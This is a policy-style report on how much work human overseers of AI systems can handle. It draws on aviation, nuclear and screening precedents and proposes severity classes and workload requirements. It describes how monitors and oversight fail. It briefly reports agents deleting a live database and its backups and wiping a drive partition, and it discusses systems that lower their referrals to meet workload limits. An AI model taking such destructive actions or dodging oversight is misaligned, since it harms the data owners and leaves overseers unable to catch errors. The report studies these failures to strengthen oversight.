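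EASA says that if an AI system replaces one of two people who check each other's work, the operator's procedures should be at least as effective as they were with two people. This comes close to a performance requirement. To show that the procedures meet it, a manufacturer would have to know how many errors the human pair caught, and few organisations have measured that.

Issue 02 also says that a system that fails should diagnose the failure, tell the user what went wrong, propose a solution and help carry it out. This could save the user a great deal of work during a failure. But if the part that has failed also produces the diagnosis, the user has no independent way to judge it. The guidance separately suggests letting users switch off an AI function so that its wrong outputs do not distract them. This is a simpler way to reduce their workload, provided they can manage without the function.

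According to EASA, the EU regulation on air traffic services covers controllers' stress, fatigue and rosters but does not require human factors work in the design of their equipment. As with Articles 14 and 26, the employer has duties towards controllers, but nobody has a clear duty to design equipment that keeps their work manageable.

EASA's 2026 paper says that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, but offers no measure or threshold for judging this.

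The same paper contains an incentive that could work against this aim. It says that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone or something fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people do the verifying, an organisation can avoid assurance work on the tool by giving its staff more to check. The condition is reasonable if verification is full and independent, but the regulator would need evidence that staff can keep it up.

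### Proposals for remote and absent users

EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, describing it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI written in response to the AI Act. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reports that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, including human factors, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet replied to them, and that the second proposal was still to come. EASA does not appear to have issued a final text or the second proposal since, so manufacturers still have no binding AI specifications.

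In June 2026 the agency also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3. This level allows operations in which the user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. A personal blog, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight in the draft. Under *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent technical system does the monitoring instead of a person. According to the blog, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14.

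Remote oversight spares people long hours of watching for rare events, but the supervisor starts with little idea of what is happening, and many systems may raise alerts at once. A rule for level 3A would therefore need to specify how long an aircraft can remain safe while it waits for a response. Delegated oversight avoids both weaknesses, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system. A technical monitor could help people do that, but it is not a natural person. EASA may have more room to depart from the wording because the article does not bind aircraft manufacturers directly.

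### Where the law does regulate staffing

US federal regulations set minimum staffing levels for nuclear power plants. A plant with one operating reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on site on every shift. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and a licensed person must be at the controls. Separate fatigue rules limit control room staff to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days.

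A fixed minimum works well when plants are alike, but the standard table didn't cover NuScale, a company that wanted to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. The table stops at three reactors, with no more than two in one room. The NRC already had a procedure for such cases, published in 2005. An applicant analyses the operators' tasks, proposes a crew and shows in trials that the crew can cope. NuScale tested crews in a simulator on demanding scenarios, including problems on several reactors at once. It first planned for six licensed operators, and in 2021 the NRC accepted a plan for three.

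To run 12 reactors with three people instead of following the standard rule, the company had to produce evidence that this crew could cope when things went wrong. AI regulators could likewise set a cautious default limit and allow developers to exceed it if they prove that overseers can manage. This would cost much more for AI than for reactors if developers had to repeat the trials each time they updated a model.

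US rules prohibit one person from flying more than one small drone at a time, unless the FAA grants a waiver. In 2023, China similarly limited the number of driverless taxis per remote operator. Inspectors can easily check such ratios, but the ratios do not show how much help each machine needs.

California regulates response times instead. AB 1777, a state law that took effect in July 2026, requires companies that run driverless cars to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency services. Emergency officials can also send a message marking an area to avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay out of that area. If these rules had applied during the San Francisco power cut, emergency workers who were stuck on hold would have had another way to clear the cars from the area.

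A required response time lets each company decide how many people to employ and how much to automate. It also applies during surges, which an average ratio hides. But unless a company has to show in advance that it can cope with a citywide event, the regulator may discover that it is too thinly staffed only when it misses the deadline in a real emergency. A short deadline can also reward hasty answers, so a rule that sets one should include a measure of correctness.

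### The case against oversight mandates

Some critics think laws like Article 14 can do harm. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies. Its two main criticisms are that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, partly because of automation bias, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm, promise that an official will review each result, and then hold the official responsible for the algorithm's mistakes.

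Green wants to put the burden of proof on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This goes well beyond Article 14, which lets a provider argue that its design allows effective oversight without showing that any overseer has caught an error.

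Supporters of mandates see the overseer as a backstop. Under Article 14, oversight should address risks "in particular" where they persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Providers must still meet those requirements, so on this view the reviewer is not an excuse for a bad system. A person can also notice a problem that no designer foresaw, and anyone the system has wronged can appeal to a human. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) argues for giving the overseer "a real job" on the practical grounds that oversight costs a little at first and saves much more later.

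The backstop argument describes the law accurately, but it depends on companies keeping their other safeguards as strong once a reviewer is in place. Under Green's proposal, serious errors can be so rare that an agency might need years of data to show that its reviewers catch them, and a strict rule could keep out tools that do more good than harm. A trial with deliberately difficult cases would give earlier evidence, but only about the kinds of error its designers had thought of.

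The two positions are compatible in principle, since a law could require both an overseer and evidence that the overseer is effective. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should require only awareness of automation bias rather than regulate the resulting risk directly. They also argue that its focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Workload is one such condition, and deployers control much of it.

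### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb moral and legal responsibility, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the pattern because only the driver faced a criminal charge, though investigators also criticised the company.

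Under the AI Act, an organisation that breaches its oversight duties as a provider or deployer can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. The Act sets no fine for the individual overseer. But Article 26 requires an employer to assign oversight to people with training and authority, and after an accident those qualifications could make it easier to argue that the overseer should have known better. A record of how many cases the overseer had to handle that day would help their defence.

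Civil liability is less settled. Bauer notes that the Commission dropped a planned law on AI liability in February 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which member states had to adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, will help injured people obtain evidence and prove a defect. Until the high-risk duties begin, Bauer expects contracts to determine whether a promise of human backup has any force.

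### A model of promises to provide human backup

Bauer's paper presents a mathematical model of such contracts, in which firms sell human backup for AI work and promise to pay if the work fails. It does not cover fines for individual overseers. A client cannot see whether a firm maintains capable staff, because the output looks the same until the AI makes a mistake. But a large promised payment can indicate that it does, since a firm without capable staff would expect to pay more often.

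For the client to recover its loss on average, the promise has to be large enough to allow for failures that it cannot prove:

minimum promised payment = value of the work / chance of proving a failure

If the work is worth €100,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the firm has to promise to pay at least €200,000. The chance of proof falls when the AI system that checks the work uses the same model as the system that produced it, because both may make the same mistake. If this reduced the chance to 30%, the firm would have to promise about €333,000. The firm must also be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

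Enforcement is the main difficulty, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a penalty. If they allow only the client's actual loss, the promised payment cannot exceed €100,000, which is enough only if the client can prove every failure. English courts may allow more when the payment protects a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that maintaining human backup could be such an interest, but only if clients can already tell real backup from false claims of it, which requires courts to enforce large promises. The model therefore has two stable outcomes in England, with courts enforcing either large promises or only compensation. If insurers stopped covering AI liability for long enough, the market could move to the second outcome and stay there after cover returned.

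These conclusions rest on the strong assumptions that firms always promise the most the law could allow, and that courts enforce the promise in full if they recognise the interest in human backup and otherwise award only compensation. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model from legal sources and an earlier paper, not from data on contracts, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Bauer had a computer check part of the proofs, but this shows only that the checked conclusions follow from the assumptions.

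Even in the model, the loss from the worse outcome is limited, because the parties can write their contract differently. They could make the payment part of the main bargain instead of a penalty for breaking it. A client could also ask for something easier to verify than competence, such as a minimum number of staff on duty or a maximum number of cases for each reviewer.

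## How could severity classes for oversight workload be written for AI systems?

No published scheme for general AI systems seems to grade a failure by its effect on the people overseeing the system, as the US aeroplane rule does for pilots, though a draft standard or a company's internal procedures may do so. The public scales mostly grade harm. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a severity scale with ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, but none for a supervisor's workload. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score each error in an agent's log from 0 to 10, but the score doesn't measure the time someone spends finding the error. *Toward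 Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) names "verification fatigue" as a risk, but an engineer would still need to know how much is acceptable.

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for treating a weakened safeguard as serious even when nobody has been hurt. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a US utility that notified the NRC in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. A review team that can't catch errors for eight hours has similarly lost a safeguard.

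### Triage of agent failures by severity

The nearest proposal is in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the failures of AI agents by how urgently a person needs to look at them. It adapts the four severity categories of MIL-STD-882E and attaches a response to each.

| Level | Effect of the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Alert a person immediately and halt automated processing |
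| L2, critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews the result before anyone relies on it |
| L3, marginal | Produces degraded but usable results | People check samples periodically |
| L4, negligible | Has minimal effect | Software handles it, or it waits |

One test of this approach used an AI system that checks company accounts for an audit. The system ran 220 times on invented accounts for 120 companies. For 100 of the companies, it processed one clean set of documents and one with a planted error. The system had known defects, such as treating every document as an invoice. Automatic monitors recorded 10,453 findings, and fixed rules sent 243 of them, about 2%, to people.

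This reduction is less impressive than it looks because it largely reflects the severity levels suggested in advance for each monitor. Of the 243 findings sent to people, 220 came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden system files as missing documents. Only L2 and L3 findings occurred, so the test never triggered the order to halt. The monitors also behaved the same whether or not the accounts contained a planted error, so they could not help a reviewer find one. Boston and colleagues conclude that the system's basic defects were masking the errors and that developers should fix those defects first, which is reasonable advice for an immature system.

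Boston and colleagues grade failures to decide who should review them, but they don't grade the work of reviewing. This matters for failures like the simulator's quirk, which did no damage to the audit but produced nine-tenths of the findings that people were supposed to investigate. If each finding took 20 minutes to investigate, the quirk would account for 73 of the 81 hours of work. An analyst would soon recognise the same false finding in every run and dismiss it, but a fault that raised a slightly different one each time would take much more time. Boston and colleagues include the burden of human review under "efficiency", one of three things they want to monitor. However, their severity levels don't mention it, and the two efficiency monitors in the test recorded no findings.

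Users' severity ratings can also miss the workload a failure creates. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) had 73 experienced users rate 23 kinds of agent failure from 1 to 5. Getting around security controls averaged 4.24, while asking for help too often averaged 1.93. Asking too rarely was among the failures that users considered both severe and hard to notice. But each participant read a short scenario about a single task, so the low rating for asking too often may not hold for someone who gets forty needless questions a day. The ratings also didn't always match the work that people described. Two users threw away an agent's work, and one of them redid the job by hand, yet one called the failure "slightly serious" and the other "not at all serious".

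### What breaks when the aviation classes are transferred

Another option is to copy the aviation classes. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies them to an imagined system that uses neural networks to keep a landing aeroplane on the runway's centre line. The FAA sponsored the study, but it isn't FAA policy. The classes fit this system much better than they fit a fleet of office agents, because the networks are part of an aeroplane, where engineers already have an established way to trace a failure's effects on the aircraft, crew and passengers.

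Aviation limits count failures per flight hour, and most AI systems have no equivalent unit. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses miles driven for autonomous vehicles, but for deepfakes it has to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that data on deployment and use are missing for most AI harms. It gives no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Limits for neighbouring aviation classes also differ by a factor of 100, so an estimate that uncertain could not show which limit a system met.

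Even with good data, the fault rate depends on the unit chosen. Suppose a coding agent has a fault once in 10,000 actions and takes 200 actions an hour. Each agent then has one fault every 50 hours, but a person who supervises 50 agents faces one every hour. For oversight workload, the most useful unit is probably an hour of an overseer's time on duty, which an employer can count from the rota. But the developer may not know how many agents each customer will assign to one person.

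Developers also can't estimate the rates of rare failures in advance. Aviation permits about one hazardous failure in 10 million hours. Five overseers who each work 40 hours a week log about 10,400 hours a year, so they would need almost a thousand years to reach that total. Test results from one setting may not carry over to another. In the study by Paul and colleagues, a network trained on morning images had a squared error about 45 times as large at night as in the morning. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, argue that certification by detailed rules is insufficient for machine learning because it depends on verifying systems that behave deterministically. For ordinary software, aviation requires more development assurance instead of a failure rate. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*,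 identify evidence that could support such assurance for machine learning, but leave open how to decide how critical a component is and how much evidence would be enough.

Many copies of an AI system can also fail together, for instance after a bad update, and an average failure rate doesn't show how many failures overseers must handle at the same time. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) handle a related problem by grouping incidents that share a root cause and grading the group. A scheme for oversight workload would need to do the same, because overseers have to deal with all the incidents in the group.

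Overseers of AI agents also have no common training. Because pilots hold licences and learn standard procedures, the FAA can ask whether a failure would overload a pilot. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that earlier research on supervising automation studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas ordinary users now give agents open-ended tasks in plain language. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. The definition of a severity class therefore has to specify whose workload it refers to.

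Severity classes can still cover harmful behaviour that isn't a malfunction. Paul and colleagues found failure conditions arising from "both faulty and expected behavior". For example, a filter can correctly reject unfamiliar images, leaving the network with nothing from which to calculate the aeroplane's position. Assessors can catch such cases if they ask what happens when a function is lost, whatever the cause. The same approach works for oversight, where one system can need more review than another without malfunctioning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work, about a third more than the 29.6% they had to review for the other.

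Wang and colleagues add that the same model doing the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does before a user is next involved. A severity class should therefore apply to a particular deployment, including its staff, rather than to the model.

### An illustrative four-class scheme

The four classes below are this report's own illustration. No regulator or standards body has adopted them, and the cut-offs are arbitrary. An assessor first states how many agents and overseers there are, how much training the overseers have had and what share of errors they are required to catch. The assessor then calculates two numbers for the failure:

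demand ratio = oversight workload during the failure / oversight capacity

detection loss = 1 − (share of errors caught during the failure / share required)

A demand ratio above 1 means the team has more work than it can do well. If the team must catch 80% of errors but catches only 60% during the failure, the detection loss is 25%.

The assessor also looks for three aggravating facts:

- The detection loss is more than half.
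- Overseers can't tell, in time to respond, that they have more to check than usual.
- Nobody can undo some of the agents' actions.

| Class | Demand and detection | Aggravating facts |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Demand rises but stays within capacity, and detection stays at the required rate | Not counted |
| Serious | Demand exceeds capacity, or detection falls below the required rate | None |
| Severe | As for serious | One |
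| Critical | As for serious | Two or three |

The "or" matters here, as it does in the aviation definitions, because a failure can reduce overseers' visible work while letting more errors get past them, and a definition based on demand alone would not cover that failure. Awareness matters because a team that knows it has too much to check can pause the agents or call for help. Reversibility matters because people can correct a missed error later if its effects are reversible. Gomez and colleagues likewise make irreversibility a separate criterion in their framework.

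The scheme adds up the aggravating facts because rating each kind of damage separately can understate the overall damage. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents. Two, involving deepfakes and psychological harm, scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe.

The classes do not set permitted failure rates, because developers could rarely show that they met such a rate for the worst failures. A class would mainly determine how much evidence a developer must provide that the failure is unlikely or that the team could cope with it.

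### Forty coding agents and four faults

Suppose five people oversee 40 coding agents. Each agent sends two requests an hour, and each request takes two minutes to review, so the team has 160 minutes of work an hour. In trials, the team caught the required 80% of errors as long as it had no more than 200 minutes of work an hour. Its capacity is therefore 200 minutes, two-thirds of the 300 minutes five people have in an hour. The normal demand ratio is 160/200, or 0.8. The agents work on separate copies of the code, so people can undo most of the agents' actions.

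In the mildest fault, an update makes the agents' explanations wordier and each review takes 10% longer. Demand rises to 176 minutes an hour, or 88% of capacity, but the team catches as many errors as before, so the fault is slight.

Next, a faulty setting makes the agents ask for help three times as often. The team now has 480 minutes of work an hour, 2.4 times its capacity. To keep up, reviewers cut each review to 75 seconds, and their catch rate falls to 55%, a detection loss of 31%. They can see the queue and undo the agents' changes, so the fault is classed as serious.

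The third fault silently discards a third of the requests, and the agents carry on as if someone had approved them. The team's visible work drops to about half its capacity, so the shift seems unusually easy. If errors are spread evenly across requests, the catch rate falls from 80% to 53%, because a third of the errors never reach a reviewer. The fault is severe because detection falls by one-third and nobody can tell.

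The fault is still severe after someone discovers it. Reviewers can no longer assume that an agent that doesn't ask for help is working normally, so they have to check everything. If each of the 40 agents takes 30 actions an hour and each action takes a minute to check, that is 1,200 minutes of work an hour, six times the team's capacity of 200. The team can properly check only a sixth of the actions, so it misses most errors. Pausing the agents stops new work from arriving, but if the fault had lasted eight hours, the team would need 48 hours to check the 9,600 past actions.

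In the worst case, all 40 agents are moving customer databases when a shared error makes them delete the old copies before checking the new ones. Wang and colleagues include a real incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The shared error is a critical fault because reviewers can't respond at that speed or restore the data.

| Fault | Demand ratio | Detection loss | Can overseers tell in time? | Can they undo it? | Class |
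|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews take 10% longer | 0.88 | None | Yes | Yes | Slight |
| Requests triple | 2.4 | 31% | Yes | Yes | Serious |
| A third of requests vanish, before discovery | 0.53 | 33% | No | Yes | Severe |
| A third of requests vanish, after discovery | 6 | 83% | Yes | Yes | Severe |
| All agents delete data at once | About 25 in the first minute | Nearly 100% | No | No | Critical |

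The last demand ratio depends heavily on the measurement period. Forty alerts at two minutes each add 80 minutes of work. Averaged over an hour, this work brings demand to only 1.2 times capacity, which looks much milder than the tripled requests. An assessor should therefore measure the ratio over the time that overseers have to prevent the damage.

### Where two assessors could disagree

Assessors could reasonably put the tripled requests in any of three classes. One might call the fault slight, assuming that the team would quickly pause two-thirds of the agents and bring demand back to 160 minutes an hour. The aviation rule allows manufacturers to count a crew's response in a similar way. Another assessor might call the fault serious, doubting that anyone would pause agents with a deadline approaching. A third might call it severe, expecting hurried reviewers to catch only 35% of errors,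 a detection loss of 56%. The 737 MAX accidents are a reason to test such assumptions before relying on them.

Staffing can also change the class. If one of the five overseers is ill, capacity falls to 160 minutes an hour, and reviews that take 10% longer push the team over its limit. A developer could call the fault slight while a customer with fewer staff correctly calls it serious.

Small faults can also accumulate. If three successive updates each make reviews 10% longer, demand reaches 213 minutes an hour, which is over capacity. An assessor who compares each update with the previous one might call all three slight. Comparing each update with a fixed starting point avoids this. For harms that build up gradually, Gomez and colleagues similarly suggest that an organisation set a tolerance in advance and act when the harm exceeds it.

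Reversibility is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that deleted an entire drive partition when it was supposed to clear one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, where an assessor might have expected to find the files, and recovery largely failed. Gomez and colleagues distinguish restoring a system's technical state from restoring the state of society. If an agent publishes customers' medical records, for example, an engineer can take the page down in a minute, but people who have read the records will still know what they say.

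Assessors' own experience may also affect their judgement. In Mittal and colleagues' study, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.6 points less severe on the five-point scale than people who only thought it plausible. They may have known how to deal with it or grown used to it. A panel that includes both kinds of assessor and records the assumptions behind each answer would at least make the difference visible.

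### Do such classes give false precision?

These classes may look more exact than the evidence justifies. In the example, the 55% catch rate under tripled requests might come from a trial in which reviewers caught 22 of 40 planted errors. The true rate could then plausibly be between about 40% and 69%, so the detection loss could be between 13% and 50%. The upper end is at the boundary between serious and severe. A company could report "serious" as if it were a measurement, and a manager who saw only the label wouldn't know how uncertain it was.

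Exact thresholds can also leave gaps. Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, for setting its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. But they also criticise vague terms such as the EU AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health", because these give developers no measurable threshold. They prefer the approach of the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which use several moderate thresholds, such as more than 10% of users affected or a failure lasting more than 24 hours.

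Even rough classes require an assessor to state a capacity, a catch rate and a response time, which someone else can test. The alternative is often a promise to keep a "human in the loop", which is vaguer. All four faults in the example are compatible with that promise, because five people are on duty throughout. A team could meet it whether its reviews take slightly longer or it never sees a third of the requests.

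The objection is strong against the exact cut-offs, and would be even stronger if anyone attached aviation-style probabilities to the classes, but it is much weaker against the questions behind the cut-offs. Changing the cut-off for detection loss from 50% to 40% would not change the class of any fault in the example, and the mass deletion would be the worst under almost any sensible rule. Classes like these are therefore better for deciding which failures to investigate first, and how thoroughly, than for calculating accident risk.

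## Which requirements would keep the workload within limits, and how can they be tested?

Six requirements could together keep oversight workload within what people can handle. They cover how much work each overseer gets, what the system does when nobody responds, how many systems may request help at once, how many alerts are false, how much information and time each decision gets, and how employers staff and rotate the job. Some industries already have versions of these rules, but for AI systems in general all six are proposals. They also need a limit on missed errors, because a developer could meet several of them just by making the system request help less often.

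### A ceiling on demand

A ceiling keeps overseers within the range where trials have shown that they catch enough errors. It needs a figure for surges as well as for normal running. For the 40 coding agents and five overseers in the earlier example, the surge requirement could read:

> When the agents' requests triple for one hour, with 40 agents deployed and five trained overseers on duty, the system shall give the overseers no more than 200 minutes of work in that hour, and the overseers shall catch at least 80% of the errors planted in the agents' work, including errors in work that no agent referred to them.

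When requests triple, the review work must take no more than 200 minutes, and reviewers must still catch at least 80% of errors. An assessor should calculate the minutes from review times in trials where the team met its target. Review times measured during the surge would understate the workload if reviewers were hurrying.

Without a ceiling, tripled requests would create 480 minutes of work an hour. Each overseer can do 40 minutes of careful review an hour, so the company would need 12 overseers instead of five. Or it could keep the five and pause some agents. At the tripled rate, each agent creates 12 minutes of work an hour, so 16 agents could keep running while 24 waited. Pausing is probably cheaper than paying seven extra people who are rarely needed, unless the agents' work is urgent.

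The version of the requirement for normal operation should allow for a few hours over the limit. If the usual 80 requests an hour arrive at random, they will create more than 200 minutes of work in about one hour out of 75, even when nothing is wrong.

### When nobody answers, or everyone asks

A *safe default* is what a system does if its supervisor doesn't answer in time. The cars in San Francisco waited where they were, which was harmful when they were in an intersection. An agent drafting a report can stop, but one halfway through moving a database may have to finish or undo the step first. Approving a request automatically after a delay is a poor default, because more actions go through unread as the queue gets longer.

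Engineers can test what the system does by default when its supervisor doesn't answer by cutting off all answers at random points in a task and checking what state the system ends up in. Requiring a safe default means losing some work and doing the engineering to give the system a safe state to return to. Some tasks can't be stopped safely once they have started, so the system should ask its supervisor before starting them.

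The safe default also makes it possible to limit how many requests reach overseers at once. If 40 agents stop because of the same faulty setting, their overseers need only one question. Software could group requests that share a cause, pass on only as many as the team can handle, and keep the other agents in their safe default. A developer can also install each update on four of the 40 agents first, so that a bad update causes at most a tenth of the possible surge in requests.

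The evidence for such limits is mostly indirect. The Milford Haven explosion and the San Francisco power cut show the harm unlimited demand can do, but not that a cap would have prevented it. Grouping requests is also risky because an overseer who answers a grouped question wrongly makes the same mistake 40 times. A cap could also delay urgent requests, so they need a way around it.

### Alerts worth acting on

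Requiring a minimum share of alerts to be genuine would discourage the use of monitors that flag almost everything, although the evidence that false alarms make people ignore alerts is mixed.

The drawback of this requirement is more missed faults. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 99% of faults and 5% of normal outputs, and with one fault in 1,000 outputs, only 2% of its alerts were real. Suppose a regulator required 20% of alerts to be real. Under the signal detection model, the developer could meet this by raising the same monitor's alert threshold, which would cut alerts from about 510 to 45 per 10,000 outputs. But the monitor would then miss 10% of faults instead of 1%.

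The share of alerts that are real also depends on how often the system fails. If the developer then made faults ten times rarer, the stricter monitor would still raise about 36 false alerts per 10,000 outputs, but only about 2% of its alerts would be real. The system would fail the requirement even though it had become safer. A limit on false alerts per overseer per hour avoids this problem and more closely reflects what tires people.

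### Information and time for each decision

According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor a system only if the relevant information is available, they notice it and they interpret it correctly. Even complete information may be useless if it arrives late or is scattered across several programs. Every request could be required to show the proposed action, its likely consequences, whether the action is reversible, and the original evidence as well as the agent's summary.

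The time each decision needs depends on the task, so it has to be measured in trials. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the kinds of errors the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades.

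The workshops suggest giving overseers information about where a system is weak. But they explored what people experienced and needed, and did not measure how many wrong grades each approach caught. Overseers who look only where they expect errors will miss the unexpected ones, so they should also check a random sample.

Giving overseers more time per decision requires fewer decisions or more staff. A rule that keeps each request on the screen for a minimum time would be easy to enforce, but an overseer can spend that time looking at something else.

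### Staffing, rotation and the design of the job

In European airport security, a screener may inspect X-ray images for at most 20 minutes before taking a ten-minute break or changing tasks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, point out that this limit did not come from research on X-ray inspection. They tested the limit over four months at an airport, where 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time and 19 kept to about 20 minutes.

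The two groups detected almost the same share of test images, 85.5% and 85.7%. In the group with longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners viewed many images per minute. In those periods they also decided faster and sent fewer bags for hand searches. An earlier study by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found a similar pattern. At more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks, though people who took breaks reported less distress.

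A fixed time limit may therefore be stricter than necessary in quiet periods. A better rule might shorten sessions as the rate of requests rises. But the evidence for longer sessions is limited, because the screeners in the field study worked in a quiet room and could stop when they felt tired. Differences between individual screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in detection as time, workload and the other measured conditions combined, so selection and training may matter more than session length.

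Rotation is expensive if people only rest between sessions. With 20 minutes on and 10 off, an employer needs three people for every two posts. Giving them other useful work instead reduces this cost and may also improve the job. Faas and colleagues use a model of work design called SMART, in which a good job is stimulating, lets people master skills, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. A workload limit addresses only the last of these.

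Employers can undo much of this by how they judge performance. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for quickly accepting an AI system's outputs. When they applied their oversight template to a hiring system, they also found that designating two overseers risked leaving neither feeling responsible. A staffing requirement should therefore specify who decides each case and forbid targets based on the number of approvals.

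### The incentive to stay silent

The main objection to a workload ceiling is that it rewards a system for not referring cases to its overseers. Imagine two systems that each make 100 errors. The first refers 90 of them to its overseers, who catch 80. The second refers only 40, and its overseers, who have more time, catch 38. The second system easily meets the ceiling, and its overseers catch a larger share of the errors they see (95%, compared with 89% for the first), but 62 of its errors get through, compared with 20 for the first system.

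The objection holds for a ceiling alone. The surge requirement above avoids the problem by counting planted errors in all the agents' work, whether or not they referred it to a supervisor. To measure this, an evaluator has to plant errors before the system decides whether to refer the work, or check a random sample of the work it did not refer.

A required catch rate can also reject the system that lets through fewer errors. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions and its overseers catch 80%, while another makes ten in the same number of actions and its overseers catch half. The second lets through five errors instead of 20, yet it would fail an 80% requirement. The most important limit is therefore on the number of uncaught errors. That number is hard to measure directly when errors are rare, so the catch rate is still useful.

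### Workload and outcomes in the MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening measured both reading workload and harm to patients. Researchers randomly assigned women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the system assessed each examination, assigned it to one or two radiologists to read, and helped them detect suspicious areas.

The 44% reduction in readings means about 1.12 readings per examination instead of two, so roughly one examination in eight still had a second reader. The reduction was first published in 2023, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

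The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers would consider the AI arrangement acceptable if its rate was no more than 20% higher than under ordinary screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026.

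| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that any increase was probably within the 20% limit, though the upper end of the interval is close to it. It did not show that AI reduced these cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a reduction. The improvement in the share of cancers found was statistically significant.

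For oversight, MASAI is good evidence that a carefully designed system can reduce people's work without an unacceptable loss of safety. It is limited as a model for other tests because it counted readings, not minutes or fatigue, and the remaining second readings may have been harder than average. It also tested only one AI system in one country, and its outcome does not show how well radiologists would cope if the AI suddenly began to fail.

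Few developers could run such a trial, so most will need quicker tests. The trial involved over 100,000 women and took almost five years from first enrolment to publication, by which time many AI systems would have changed several times. It also depended on cancers eventually becoming apparent, whereas a security flaw in an agent's code may stay hidden.

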